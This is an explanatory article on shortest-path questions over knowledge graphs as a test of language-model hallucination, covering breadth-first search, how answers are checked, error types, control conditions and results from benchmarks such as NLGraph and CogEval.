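# Shortest-path questions on knowledge graphs as a test of whether language models invent connections

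## Graphs, knowledge graphs and shortest paths

Shortest-path questions on knowledge graphs test language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. A tester supplies a network of facts, or relies on facts the model learned in training, then names two items and asks how far apart they are or what route connects them. A program can compute the right answer and check each step of the model's answer against the network to catch any connection the model made up. Researchers use these tests to study hallucination, the tendency of language models to produce statements that sound right but have no basis.

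### Graphs and distance

A graph is a set of items, called nodes, together with connections between pairs of them, called edges. Easley and Kleinberg (2010), in *Networks, Crowds, and Markets*, use the Arpanet, the forerunner of the internet, as an example. In their graph of the network as it stood in December 1970, the 13 sites are the nodes, and an edge joins two sites if a direct communication link ran between them. Drawing the sites in different places on the page would not change the graph, because only the pattern of links matters.

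A path is a sequence of nodes in which an edge joins each node to the next. A hop is one step along an edge, and the length of a path is the number of hops in it. The distance between two nodes is the length of the shortest path between them. *ImplicitHop* (Detkov, Karish and colleagues, 2026), a set of tests for language models, writes the distance from u to v as dist(u, v). It defines the distance from a node to itself as 0, and the distance between nodes with no path between them as infinite. A node that is one hop away by one route and two hops away by another is at distance 1.

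Erdős numbers are probably the best-known distances of this kind. The nodes are researchers, an edge joins any two who have published a paper together, and a researcher's Erdős number is their distance from the mathematician Paul Erdős, who had 507 coauthors. Two nodes can have several equally short paths between them. In lecture slides from UC Irvine, for example, one researcher has an Erdős number of 3 through 11 different three-hop paths.

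### Facts as edges

In a knowledge graph, nodes represent things in the world and each edge is labelled with the name of a relation. Hogan, Blomqvist and colleagues (2020), in *Knowledge Graphs*, describe it as a graph of data meant to accumulate knowledge of the real world, but note that the definition is still disputed. The phrase dates back to at least 1972, but its current popularity began in 2012, when Google announced its Knowledge Graph. Large public knowledge graphs include Wikidata, which volunteers build, and DBpedia, which is extracted from Wikipedia.

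The unit of a knowledge graph is the triple: a subject, a relation and an object, as in (Santiago, capital of, Chile). Each triple is one edge. The survey *Uncertainty Management in the Construction of Knowledge Graphs* (2024) treats triples as the atoms of the whole structure and gives "facts" as another name for them. Here are eight, about invented countries and alliances:

| | Subject | Relation | Object |
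|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Arden | borders | Belmar |
| 2 | Arden | is a member of | Coast League |
| 3 | Delphine | is a member of | Coast League |
| 4 | Belmar | borders | Eskova |
| 5 | Eskova | has diplomatic relations with | Farrow |
| 6 | Delphine | borders | Farrow |
| 7 | Eskova | is a member of | Northern Pact |
| 8 | Farrow | is a member of | Northern Pact |

These eight edges connect seven nodes: five countries and two alliances. The Coast League appears in two facts but is a single node. W3C, which sets standards for the web, uses the same rule in its standard for storing such data, *RDF 1.2 Concepts and Abstract Data Model* (2026). A term that appears in several triples is one term used several times. In the example, Arden and Delphine are connected only through such shared terms, since no fact mentions both.

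### Breadth-first search by hand

The standard way to find the distance from Arden to Farrow is breadth-first search, which Edward Moore published in 1959 as a way of finding the shortest route out of a maze. Easley and Kleinberg explain it with friends. You first list your friends, then any of their friends you have not already listed, and so on. Each round is a layer, and a person's layer number is their distance from you.

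For now, the search ignores direction, so it can follow a fact from either end to the other. Arden is at distance 0. Only facts 1 and 2 mention Arden, and they lead to Belmar and the Coast League, which are at distance 1. Fact 4 leads from Belmar to Eskova, and fact 3 leads from the Coast League to Delphine, so Eskova and Delphine are at distance 2. From Eskova, fact 5 leads to Farrow and fact 7 to the Northern Pact. Fact 6 also leads from Delphine to Farrow, which is at distance 3.

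The search reached Farrow twice in the same layer, so there are two shortest paths. One runs Arden, Belmar, Eskova, Farrow. The other runs Arden, Coast League, Delphine, Farrow. A program that keeps only the first route it finds to each node would report just one of them, although both are correct. A four-hop route that goes from Eskova to Farrow through the Northern Pact is also a valid path, because every step is a fact in the table, but it is not a shortest one.

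Finding a three-hop route is easier than showing that the distance is three. As Easley and Kleinberg point out about two of the Arpanet sites, that also requires ruling out any shorter route. In the example the check is quick. Arden's neighbours are Belmar and the Coast League, and Farrow's are Eskova, Delphine and the Northern Pact. Neither country is on the other's list, so they are not one hop apart, and the lists share no name, so they are not two hops apart. With several hundred facts, the same check means searching the whole list to confirm that no shorter route exists. Breadth-first search does this check along the way, because any shorter route would have turned up in an earlier layer.

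### Direction, weight and missing edges

A triple has a direction, from subject to object. Under the strict rule, as in the survey *Comprehensible Artificial Intelligence on Knowledge Graphs* (2024), a path can follow an edge only from its first node to its second. Arden still leads to Belmar and the Coast League, but both of the Coast League's edges point into it, so the search can't continue from there to Delphine. The distance from Arden to Farrow is still 3, but the only remaining path goes through Belmar and Eskova.

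In the opposite direction, the strict rule makes the distance from Farrow to Arden infinite, because Farrow leads only to the Northern Pact, which has no outgoing edges. This is partly an accident of how someone recorded the facts. If Arden borders Belmar then Belmar borders Arden, and a careful builder would store both edges. Membership runs only one way, though, so the route through the Coast League would stay closed even if the table listed every border in both directions. The graph query languages that Hogan and colleagues describe have an operator for following an edge in reverse. The test designer chooses whether to allow this, and a question that doesn't state the choice can have two defensible answers.

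Edges can also carry a weight, a number such as a mileage or a price. The shortest path is then the one with the smallest total weight, which may not have the fewest hops. Suppose the edge from Belmar to Eskova had a weight of five and every other edge had a weight of one. Ignoring direction again, the route through Belmar would total seven and the route through the Coast League three, so they would no longer tie. Plain breadth-first search can miss the shortest path in a weighted graph, so programmers use other methods, such as Dijkstra's algorithm. The facts in a knowledge graph usually have no weights, so every edge counts as one hop.

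The table has no fact linking Arden directly to Farrow. Whether that means they share no border depends on which of two conventions applies. Under the closed-world assumption, the graph is a complete description, so any fact missing from it is false. Under the open-world assumption, a connection missing from the graph may still exist. This suits most real knowledge graphs better because they are incomplete. Hogan and colleagues, who describe both conventions, give the example of a tourism graph for Chile that records no flight between Arica and Viña del Mar, although there may be one.

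A test that scores answers against a graph in effect adopts the closed-world assumption. This causes no errors when the countries are invented, because the table contains every fact about them. With real data, a model might state a true connection that is missing from Wikidata, and a strict checker would count it as an invention.

### How a model receives a graph

The usual way to give a language model a graph is to write its facts as text in the prompt, alongside the question. In *Why LLMs Hallucinate on Structured Knowledge* (2026), the prompt contains 20 facts about films, each written as a triple such as "Conspiracy release_year 2001". The format is simpler for graphs without named relations. Detkov and colleagues list the node labels and then the edges, written like "AB-CD, YE-LY".

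The other source is training. A model trained on a lot of text about countries can often say which ones border each other without being given a list, so a tester can ask it for a route from memory. *When Do Hallucinations Arise?* (2026) assumes that knowledge learned this way has an underlying graph, whose nodes are people and other entities and whose relations stay the same however a question is worded. The assumption is convenient, but the knowledge sits in the model's parameters and nobody can print it out as a list of triples, so testers examine it indirectly. Detkov and colleagues take chains of facts from Wikidata, such as the one needed to say what year the director of *Jaws* was born, and ask the model about each fact separately. They test it on the whole chain only if it gets every fact right.

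No single fact contains a route, whichever source the facts come from. The path through Belmar and Eskova uses facts 1, 4 and 5. In a list of 300 they might be on lines 212, 9 and 140, with nothing to mark them as belonging together. Each fact becomes relevant only once the previous one is known. A reader has no reason to look for Belmar's neighbours before learning that Belmar is a neighbour of Arden, and by then the line about Belmar may have gone by. OpenAI gave this reason for building a similar search task in *Introducing GPT‑4.1 in the API*, saying that the model has to reason across several positions in the prompt and cannot solve the task in one pass from top to bottom. (One pass is enough only for someone who memorises the entire list.) The company compares the task to jumping between files when writing code, or cross-referencing documents to answer a legal question.

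The W3C standard specifies that the order of the facts does not affect what a graph means, but it can greatly affect a model's answers. *Teaching LLMs to See Graphs* (2026) kept the model and the graphs fixed and changed only the order of the nodes in the prompt. On graphs of 128 nodes, accuracy was 94.0% when the nodes on the path came first and in forward order, and 37.3% when they came in reverse order about three quarters of the way through. A second model, designed so that its output does not depend on the order, kept the same prediction in 11,997 of 12,000 cases.

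Distance in the text may not be the right explanation for this. Zhang, Meng and Collier (2026), in *Failure Modes in Multi-Hop QA*, placed two needed documents among 16 irrelevant ones and varied their positions. When both were in the same third of the prompt, the gap between them hardly affected accuracy, but which third they were in did. Ministral-8B-Instruct, a small open model, answered 29.71% of one set of questions correctly with both documents in the first third and 18.67% with both in the middle. With one document in each, it answered 21.54% correctly, less than the average of the two, so the badly placed document pulled the result down. More encouragingly, models that wrote out their reasoning before answering did about as well with all 18 documents as with only the two they needed. The study used small models and ordinary prose, so its numbers probably carry over only loosely to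 lists of edges.

### Why testers use these questions

Any program with the graph can find a shortest path by breadth-first search, without a language model, and the work grows only in proportion to the number of nodes and edges. Shortest-path questions are useful for testing language models because the right answer involves no judgement, which avoids paying graders and having them disagree.

New questions are also easy to generate, so a tester who suspects that a model was trained on the existing ones can replace them. Detkov and colleagues draw a random number of nodes n, between 50 and 60 in their main experiment, and include each possible edge with probability p = 3/(n − 1). Each node has n − 1 possible neighbours, so it gets three on average whatever the size of the graph. With 51 nodes there are 1,275 possible pairs, p is 0.06, and about 76 of the pairs become edges. Some nodes end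 up cut off from the rest, and the designers keep them because "no path" is also an answer. The labels are random pairs of letters, so they give no hint about the structure. Each graph also has its own seed, a starting number for the random generator, which anyone can use to rebuild the identical graph.

Each step of the answer can also be checked, which is rare for things that language models write. Checking a route only requires looking up each consecutive pair of nodes in the list of edges, whereas checking a paragraph of history requires finding sources and weighing them. Suppose a model answers that Arden reaches Farrow in two hops, through Delphine. The hop from Delphine to Farrow is fact 6, but the model invented the edge from Arden to Delphine. The guess is reasonable, since two members of a coastal league could well be neighbours, but none of the eight facts supports it.

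## How an answer is checked and what the errors are

The route from Arden through Delphine to Farrow fails because no fact joins Arden to Delphine. A checking program finds this by running a fixed series of tests, and the test that an answer fails shows what kind of mistake the model made.

### The checking procedure

The program works in this order:

1. It reads the stated route out of the model's text and turns it into a list of nodes.
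2. It looks up each node in the graph's list of nodes.
3. It looks up each pair of consecutive nodes in the list of edges.
4. It compares the first and last nodes with the start and target in the question.
5. It counts the hops and compares the number with the true distance, which it computes by breadth-first search.

An answer that passes tests 1 to 4 is a valid path, and one that also passes test 5 is a shortest path. *CapNav* (Su, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark that asks models to plan routes through buildings after watching a video tour, defines a valid path by tests 2 to 4 and also requires that no node appears twice. A shortest path never repeats a node, because cutting out the loop between the two visits would leave a shorter path. *GraphArena* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) follows nearly the same order and labels each answer by where it fails.

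Tests 3 and 5 also depend on which graph the program uses. *KG-LLM-Bench* (Markowitz, Galiya and colleagues, 2025) shows the model 200 facts about countries, sampled from a graph of about 63,000. Its program finds the shortest paths in the full graph and accepts any of them, but guarantees only that at least one is in the prompt. A model could therefore score a point for a path it remembers from training, even if that path isn't in the prompt. A program that checked against the 200 facts would count the same answer as an invention. The shortest distance is the same in both graphs, because removing facts never shortens a path and the prompt always includes one of the shortest paths.

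### Accepting every shortest path

If the program checks answers against only one of the two shortest paths from Arden to Farrow, a model that gives the other path loses a point despite being correct. Su and colleagues criticise earlier navigation tests for scoring each route against a single reference path.

Many paths can tie for shortest, and *When Do Hallucinations Arise?* gives an upper limit on the number. A shortest path takes one node from each layer of the breadth-first search, so the number of shortest paths is at most the product of the layer sizes, counting only nodes that lie on some shortest path. Between Arden and Farrow there are two layers with two such nodes each, so there are at most 2 × 2 = 4 shortest paths. A tighter limit is the square root of the product of the edge counts between successive layers. Two edges lead from Arden to layer 1, two from layer 1 to layer 2,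 and two from layer 2 to Farrow. The square root of 2 × 2 × 2 is about 2.83, so there can be at most two paths, which is the actual number. In a larger graph with four layers of ten nodes between start and target, the simpler limit is 10,000.

The five tests don't need a list of all these paths, because any route that uses only real edges, joins the right two nodes and has the right number of hops is a shortest path.

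### Types of error

Here are seven wrong answers to the question of how Arden connects to Farrow, with edges followed in either direction:

| Answer | Error | What the program finds |
|---|---|---|
| Arden, Delphine, Farrow | Skipped step | No edge from Arden to Delphine; the shared Coast League is left out |
| Arden, Belmar, Farrow | Invented edge | No edge from Belmar to Farrow |
| Arden, Belmar, Grenholm, Farrow | Invented node | Grenholm is not in the graph |
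| Arden, Belmar, Eskova, Northern Pact, Farrow | Valid but too long | All edges are real, but there are 4 hops and the distance is 3 |
| Arden, Belmar, Eskova, Farrow, which is 4 hops | Wrong length | The route is right, but it has 3 hops |
| There is no path | False "no path" | The search finds a path |
| Arden, then Belmar and so on to Farrow | Unreadable format | The program cannot extract a complete route |

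A skipped step is a kind of invented edge, since the model states a connection that is not in the graph, but adding one missing node would repair the route. Markowitz and colleagues found that a common error is to link two countries directly because they share a property. A program can look for skipped steps by checking whether the two nodes have a common neighbour, but this is only a rough test. It would also flag the second answer in the table, because Belmar and Farrow have a common neighbour, Eskova. The answer alone doesn't show whether the model skipped Eskova or invented a link between Belmar and Farrow.

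If a node is invented, the edges to and from it are invented too, because a node that doesn't exist has no edges. Grenholm would cause two failures in test 3 if the program got that far. So error counts from two studies are comparable only if both studies stop checking at the same point.

A model can also name the wrong relation between two connected nodes. For example, it might write that Eskova borders Farrow when the graph connects them by diplomatic relations instead. A program that checks only whether two nodes are connected will miss this error.

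The route through the Northern Pact contains nothing false, so a study of hallucination should count it separately from the invented edges. The model read the facts correctly but didn't find, or didn't look for, a shorter route. In the fifth answer, the length is wrong probably because the model counted the route's four nodes instead of its hops.

Some scoring errors come from how answers are read. In *Labels, Sources and Routes* (2026), a study in which models move step by step through a map, the program could reject an answer for containing extra brackets, even when a human reader could tell which move was intended. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Graph Evidence Is Not Enough*, ask for the distance as a single number from 1 to 5 and score each answer in two ways. Under the strict rule, "The shortest hop count is 3." is wrong because it is a sentence. The lenient rule takes the first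 whole number in the text, so it accepts that sentence, but it also reads "3434" as a 3. The strict score may therefore understate what a model worked out, while the lenient score can give credit for digits produced by accident.

### Why a route that is too short contains an invented edge

If the true distance from a start s to a target t is d, and a model states a route from s to t with fewer than d hops, then at least one step of that route is not in the graph.

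The proof is by contradiction. If every step were an edge of the graph, the route would be a path of m hops from s to t. Then d could not be greater than m, because d is the smallest number of hops in any path from s to t. But m is less than d by assumption, so at least one step is not an edge. The argument also covers two nodes with no path between them, since their distance d is infinite and m is always less than d.

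The layers of breadth-first search also help to locate the invented edge. A real edge can lead at most one layer further out, because any neighbour of a node at distance 2 is at distance 3 or less. A route that reaches layer d in fewer than d steps must skip at least one layer, and any step that skips a layer is invented. In the route Arden, Delphine, Farrow, the layers are 0, 2 and 3, so the first step is invented.

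A route of the right length can also contain an invented edge. The route Arden, Belmar, Delphine, Farrow has three hops and its layers are 0, 1, 2 and 3, but no fact joins Belmar to Delphine. Counting only the routes that are too short therefore gives a minimum for the number of answers with invented edges. Markowitz and colleagues found that most of the routes in their test were shorter than the true distance, and concluded that the models were often inventing edges.

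### Questions that ask only for the length

If the question asks only for a number, the proof no longer helps identify invented connections. A model that answers 2 for Arden and Farrow is wrong, but it has stated no route, so there is no step to call invented. The model may have skipped the Coast League or guessed.

A model can also get the right number from a wrong route. A model that follows the false route Arden, Delphine, Farrow and counts its nodes instead of its hops will answer 3, which is correct. Tang and colleagues give a real case from a related task, finding the largest group of researchers who have all written papers with one another. The small model Llama 3 8B named four people who did not form such a group. The largest group did have four members, so a test that checked only the number would have marked the answer right.

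Scores can fall sharply when a system must also give some or all of the path. Guo and colleagues trained a system to say whether a path exists between two papers in a citation network and to name the first step. It was right about whether a path exists 96.6% of the time, but it got this right and also gave a valid first step only 59.8% of the time. Dai, Wen and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting the Graph Reasoning Ability of Large Language Models*, asked for the whole path. In their largest graphs, Llama 3 correctly reported a connection for 94% of pairs that were five hops apart, but gave a valid path for only 42%. The 94% is probably due in part to a tendency to say yes, since the model recognised only 20% of the pairs in separate parts of the graph as unconnected.

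The baseline for these questions is the score a model would get by guessing. Guo and colleagues use equal numbers of questions with the answers 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, so a model that picks at random scores 20% on average, as does one that always answers 3. Without this balance, a model can score higher by always giving the most common answer. If 60 of 100 questions have the answer 2, a model that always answers 2 scores 60%. Dai and colleagues found that earlier tests of whether two nodes are connected mostly used pairs one or two hops apart. These were easy for the models, so the overall scores were higher than they would have been on longer distances. A tester can avoid this by reporting a separate score for each distance.

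Questions that ask for a route also have a floor, and it can be high in a small graph. Suppose someone starts at Arden, picks each next edge at random and never returns to a node. Half the time they go to the Coast League, and from there the only way on leads through Delphine to Farrow. The other half they go through Belmar to Eskova, where they are equally likely to choose Farrow or the Northern Pact. They find a shortest path three times out of four without searching. The same method would rarely work in a graph of several hundred edges. Su and colleagues measured this floor for their buildings by simulating a random walker, which scored 0.29 on a scale from 0 to 1. Four human participants averaged 0.61.

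### How errors add up over several steps

A model that sometimes misreads single facts will do worse on longer routes, even if nothing else is wrong with it. If it gets each step right with probability p, and a mistake at one step doesn't affect the others, it gets all k steps of a route right with probability pᵏ.

| Steps | p = 0.99 | p = 0.98 | p = 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.90 |
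| 2 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.81 |
| 3 | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.73 |
| 5 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.59 |
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.35 |

*When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) proves the formula for any task that succeeds only if every step does. For small error rates, the chance that the task fails is roughly the error rate per step times the number of steps. With three steps and a 2% error rate per step, the task fails about 6% of the time, which matches the 0.94 in the table.

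Multiplying the accuracies of the individual look-ups gives a rough benchmark for a question that combines them. Detkov and colleagues asked models to name a node exactly one hop or exactly two hops from a starting node, without writing out any reasoning first. The models named a neighbour correctly 99–100% of the time, which predicts about 98% for two hops, but they scored 9–40%. The two-hop question takes more than two look-ups, since the model must also check that its node is not a direct neighbour. Even so, ten look-ups at 99% would give 90%. The models could read single facts, so the problem was in combining them.

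The number of look-ups matters for routes as well. Following the known route from Arden to Farrow takes three facts, but finding it by breadth-first search means looking up the neighbours of Arden, Belmar, the Coast League, Eskova and Delphine. If each look-up is 98% accurate, the chance of getting them all right is 0.90 for five look-ups and 0.94 for three. A score slightly below pᵏ therefore does not indicate a deeper problem.

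Mistakes are rarely independent, either. *GraphFlow* (2026) applies the formula to software for clinics in which each call to an outside system succeeds 97.08% of the time. The formula predicts that five calls in a row will succeed about 86% of the time, but *GraphFlow* notes that the real figure could be higher or lower, because one outage can break several calls and a failed call can succeed on a retry. Similarly, if a model misreads every fact in one question out of ten and none in the others, p is 0.90 on average, but the model gets 90% of the five-step routes right, compared with the 59% in the table.

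The estimate of p should also account for edges that don't exist. *EgoPathBench* (2026) tests models on routes through a pictured scene. One model, Astra, recognised 308 of 318 permitted moves (96.9%) but only 21 of 59 forbidden ones (35.6%). A tester who measured only the permitted moves would set p at 0.97 and expect three-step routes to succeed 91% of the time, but the model would often accept a step that the scene rules out.

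### Control conditions

A model might score high without using the graph, because it already knew the facts or picked up a pattern in the questions. Testers check each of these explanations with control conditions, versions of the test changed so that the score should differ only if the explanation is right.

Removing the graph shows how much a model can get right by guessing or from memory. If the score stays the same without the facts, the test is weak evidence of whether the model can read a graph. The instructions have to be the same in both versions. *The Answer Path and the Grounding Instruction in LLM Question Answering* (2026) describes a comparison in which a model scored 0.338 lower on four-hop questions with the facts than without them, on a scale from 0 to 1. But the model was told not to use its own knowledge when it had the facts, and was free to use it when it didn't. With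 the same strict instructions in both versions, the facts raised the score by 0.809 at one hop and by 0.147 at four hops, though the four-hop gain might be chance because only 12 questions were available. Guo and colleagues add a third version that contains the pieces of the graph in a scrambled order, to separate the effect of having the material from the effect of its arrangement.

Renaming the nodes tests for memorised facts. A model may answer from memory which countries border France, but it can't have memorised the neighbours of an invented place called Arden. Markowitz and colleagues took their invented names from a name generator and a language model to keep the prompts natural. Detkov and colleagues use random letter pairs, which also remove hints such as the word "Coast" in Coast League. Herbst, Karbevska and colleagues (2025) point out in *Lost in Serialization* that changing the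 labels doesn't change the amount of work, so a consistent drop in the score suggests that the model was relying on the labels. For example, if the target node always had the highest number, a model could learn to pick that number without looking at any edges.

Reordering the text tests whether the model depends on the layout. A common choice is to compare a random order with the order in which a breadth-first search would meet the edges, as *Can Graph Descriptive Order Affect Solving Graph Problems with LLMs?* (2024) does. The new order must keep every edge. A search from Arden that lists an edge only when it leads to a new node gives facts 1, 2, 4, 3, 5 and 7 but leaves out 6 and 8, and without fact 6 the route through the Coast League is lost. The paper avoids this by running the search over the edges instead of the nodes.

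A model may do worse after a list is reordered either because it had learned to expect a certain layout or because the new order is harder to search. Herbst and colleagues note that a sorted list puts all the neighbours of a node in one place, whereas the model has to search a shuffled list from top to bottom for every look-up. Comparing results across several random orders controls for this difficulty, since they all require about the same amount of searching.

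Deleting an edge on the route tests whether the model is repeating a route it remembers. The tester has to check that the change alters the answer. Deleting fact 4, for example, leaves the distance from Arden to Farrow at 3, because the Coast League route remains. In *Final Checkpoints Are Not Enough*, Jin, Yang and Wang (2026) tried to change one edge in each of 500 questions to make the other of two possible answers correct, and confirmed each change by breadth-first search. This worked for 405 questions. The other 95 had alternative routes that no single change could remove.

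Researchers used the test on a small model as it learned to replace written reasoning steps with internal ones. Over ten rounds of training, its accuracy on the original questions rose from 72.8% to 90.6%. But among the questions it got right, the share where it also switched to the new answer after the edit fell from 69.5% to 28.3%. A model that follows the graph should switch almost every time. To check whether edits simply confused the model, the researchers also made edits that didn't change the right answer. Late in training, on the same 345 questions, the model was right 96.81% of the time after these harmless edits and 20.87% after edits that changed the answer.

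*When Do Hallucinations Arise?* looks for remembered routes more directly, by checking each answer against both the large graph the model learned from and the part of it shown in the prompt. A route that is valid in the large graph but not in the part shown probably comes from memory. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024) uses a related method on models trained on routes through a city, forcing a detour partway through by replacing the model's next step with another valid one. The models gave valid routes without detours, but many of their routes became invalid when detours were forced.

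Paths longer than any the model has practised test whether it learned a general procedure. Success on these longer paths is called length generalisation, and according to *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (2026), more training data or a larger model often doesn't produce it. The test is only as reliable as the tester's knowledge of the training data. Cai and Lee (2025), in *Extrapolation by Association*, found that practice on longer examples of one task can help a model with longer examples of a related one, including finding a way through a maze. A model might therefore handle long paths because of practice on something else. Short paths can also appear in the training data as parts of longer ones. Training on the route Arden, Belmar, Eskova, Farrow includes the answer for Belmar and Farrow, so *When Do Hallucinations Arise?* removes from its test any shortest path that is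 contained in a training path.

Some drop in accuracy on longer paths is normal because errors add up. Only accuracy well below what the formula predicts suggests that the model learned paths of a certain length instead of a way to find them.

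## Small test graphs and the shortcuts models found in them

In 2023 researchers began to publish large sets of graph problems for language models. Most of the graphs had between 5 and 50 nodes, and the models scored well above chance on the easier ones. Over the next year or so, several groups changed the graphs or the questions, and scores often fell in ways that suggested the models were using shortcuts, rules of thumb that usually give the right answer without a search.

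### Counting how often a node appears

*Can Language Models Solve Graph Problems in Natural Language?* (Wang, Feng and colleagues, 2023) introduced NLGraph, a set of 5,902 problems of eight kinds on randomly generated graphs. In its shortest-path problems every edge has a weight, and an answer is correct only if it is a valid path with the smallest possible total weight. The easy graphs have 5 to 10 nodes and the hard ones 11 to 20. OpenAI's text-davinci-003 scored 29% on the easy graphs and 21% on the hard ones when it saw only the problem. Picking a valid path at random would have scored 6% and 7%. Adding five solved examples with written-out reasoning raised the model's score to 64% on the easy graphs, but only to 30% on the hard ones.

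The researchers also gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 a set of 19 problems and published the answers. In one graph, nodes 0 and 4 are connected only to each other. Asked whether a path runs from node 4 to node 5, GPT-3.5 answered yes and gave the route 4, 0, 6, 2, 5, which uses a nonexistent edge from 0 to 6. GPT-4 correctly answered that no path exists.

GPT-4 made a different kind of mistake on a graph with seven nodes and 19 weighted edges. It listed 18 routes from node 2 to node 3 and chose three as the shortest, each with a total weight of 5. Every edge on those routes is real, but GPT-4 never listed the route 2, 0, 5, 3, which has a total weight of 4. Ad hoc listing can work on a tiny graph, but unlike a systematic search, it can miss the best route.

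Wang and colleagues suspected that models used a shortcut in a simpler task, deciding whether any path joins two nodes. A node with many edges appears many times in the prompt and is also more likely to have a path to the other node in the question. A model could do well by answering "yes" for nodes that appear often and "no" for the rest.

They built two kinds of graph where this rule gives the wrong answer, with 120 questions on each. In the chain graphs, each separate part is a single line of nodes, and the question names the two ends. Each end appears in only one edge, yet a path joins them. In the clique graphs, each part is a dense cluster, and the question names two nodes from different clusters. Both nodes appear in many edges, but no path joins them. The table gives the percentage of correct answers from text-davinci-003.

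| Prompt | Ordinary graphs | Chains (answer always yes) | Cliques (answer always no) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problem only | 74.7 | 51.7 | 60.8 |
| Four solved examples | 83.3 | 45.0 | 73.3 |
| Four examples with written reasoning | 85.3 | 40.8 | 85.0 |
| No examples, chain of thought | 66.0 | 92.5 | 52.5 |

The chain results in the first three rows fit the suspicion, but the clique results fit it less well. With examples of written reasoning, the model scored 85% on cliques, the same as on ordinary graphs, although a model that counts mentions should have given many false "yes" answers there too. The last row looks more like a general tendency to answer "yes", which helps on chains and hurts on cliques.

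Another possible explanation for the model's failures on chains is that the paths were long. The ends of a chain are mentioned rarely, but they are also as far apart as two nodes in that part of the graph can be. In NLGraph's ordinary questions, Dai and colleagues later found that 1,051 of the 1,116 connected pairs (94%) were one or two hops apart. Giving each end of a chain a few extra neighbours would separate the two explanations, because the ends would be mentioned more often but stay the same distance apart.

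### Mazes that change

Also in 2023, Momennejad, Hasanbeig and colleagues borrowed a method from psychology in *Evaluating Cognitive Maps and planning in Large Language Models with CogEval*. Edward Tolman had found that rodents that had explored a maze with no reward in it could quickly take the shortest route to a reward once one appeared. Psychologists inferred that the animals had learned a map of the maze. They then tested this by moving the reward, opening shortcuts and blocking passages, because an animal that had only memorised a route would fail.

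The CogEval questions are short stories. In one, a lobby leads to rooms 1 and 2. Room 1 leads through room 3 to room 5, which holds 10 dollars, and room 2 leads through room 4 to room 6, which holds 50 dollars. The model has to choose the room off the lobby that leads to the most money, which is room 2. Then two doors change, so that room 3 leads to room 6 and room 4 to room 5. The right choice becomes room 1, and a model that repeats its first answer is wrong. In a detour version, a new route opens through rooms 7 and 8 while the usual door to the money is blocked.

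The researchers used six graphs and 15 such tasks, with stories about rooms, people who know each other, or objects. They tested eight models, including GPT-4, Google's Bard and Anthropic's Claude 1, running each prompt 30 times on OpenAI's models and once on the others. Many failures were routes that looped or that contained invented edges, meaning steps the story did not allow. The models did well mainly on simple structures, where remembering the route in the story was enough.

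The choice of graph affected the results more than the choice of model did. The graph had a chi-square value (a measure of how much a factor contributes) of 3,432, compared with 2,358 for the model and 304 for whether the story was about rooms, people or objects. This suggests that the shape of the graph was the main source of difficulty.

The original experiments with people used videos or series of pictures, so the models are unlikely to have seen these questions in training. The lobby question has only two answers, so a model that guesses is right half the time. It also requires comparing sums of money, and a wrong choice of room doesn't show which connection the model got wrong.

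### Distant and unconnected pairs

Dai and colleagues built their test in 2024 to fix the imbalance they had found in NLGraph. For graphs of about 10, 20 and 30 nodes, they used 50 node pairs at each distance from one to five hops. They added 200 pairs whose nodes are in disconnected parts of the graph and 50 pairs in which one node has no edges. They instructed the model to give a path or state that none exists. Any valid path counts, even if it isn't the shortest.

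They also described each graph in two ways. A neighbour list has one sentence per node, such as "Node 1 is connected to nodes 0, 2, 3", and an edge list has one sentence per edge. These are GPT-4's percentages of correct answers on the largest graphs:

| Pair | Neighbour list | Edge list |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2 hops apart | 87 | 86 |
| 3–4 hops apart | 84 | 69 |
| 5 hops apart | 76 | 58 |
| In separate parts of the graph | 30 | 34 |
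| One node has no edges | 100 | 92 |

GPT-3.5's accuracy dropped faster as distance grew. With edge lists, it gave a valid path for 92% of the pairs one or two hops apart and 38% of those five hops apart. Dai and colleagues attribute the gap between the formats to how much searching the model must do, since an edge list scatters a node's neighbours.

The bottom two rows of the table have the same correct answer, "no path", but very different scores. If a node has no edges, its name never appears in the description of the connections. Dai and colleagues suggest that the models treat any node missing from the description as isolated. This shortcut is sound when the description lists every edge. But it requires no search, so a test with many pairs that include an isolated node will overstate how well a model searches. In NLGraph, such pairs made up 199 of the 1,116 unconnected pairs.

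When both nodes had edges but lay in separate parts of the graph, GPT-4 was right 30% of the time. Any route between two such nodes must contain an invented edge, so if GPT-4 gave a route whenever it did not answer "no path", as instructed, it invented at least one edge in about 140 of the 200 questions.

Much of this comes from a tendency to answer "yes". On the smallest graphs, GPT-4 recognised 53% of these unconnected pairs, and a few solved examples in the prompt raised that to 87%. Adding instructions to work through a breadth-first search raised it only to 88%. Dai and colleagues think the examples helped by allowing the model to answer "no connection" when it found no path. So GPT-4 could often tell that it had found no path, but without the examples it made one up anyway.

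Invented edges also appeared in a task that needs no search. Dai and colleagues had GPT-4 rewrite edge lists as neighbour lists for 50 graphs averaging 20 nodes and 110 edges. It got the whole list right half of the time, and Llama 3 70B, an open model from Meta, did so 32% of the time. The errors included dropped and invented edges. The scoring is harsh because one wrong edge makes the whole list count as wrong. If the errors are independent, a model that copies each of 110 edges correctly 99.4% of the time will still get about half of the lists wrong.

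On shortest-path questions about graphs of about 10 nodes, given as neighbour lists, GPT-4 scored 88% both at one or two hops and at five when edges had no direction or weight. With directed edges, it scored 93% at one or two hops and 48% at five. Even at this size, a good score on undirected, unweighted graphs did not carry over to directed graphs, which most resemble knowledge graphs because their edges have a direction.

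Dai and colleagues also used a real knowledge graph, WN18RR, which connects English words by relations such as "hypernym" (a more general term). GPT-4 had to say whether one word leads to another and give the path. For pairs at least five hops apart, with the graph given as neighbour lists, it correctly answered that a path exists 82% of the time but gave a valid path for only 2 of 60 pairs. The graphs also grew with distance, from 82 nodes on average for pairs one hop apart to 201 for the most distant, so distance alone does not explain the errors.

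Replacing the words with ID codes separates what GPT-4 read in the graph from what it inferred from the words. With edge lists, GPT-4 gave valid paths for 64% of directly connected pairs when the graph used ID codes and 97% when it used real words. At five or more hops, real words raised the share of "yes" answers from 65% to 92%, but the share of valid paths only from 0% to 5%. For pairs with a path only in the opposite direction, where the right answer was "no path", real words lowered GPT-4's accuracy from 18% to 8%. The words seem to have made a connection look plausible whether or not the graph contained one.

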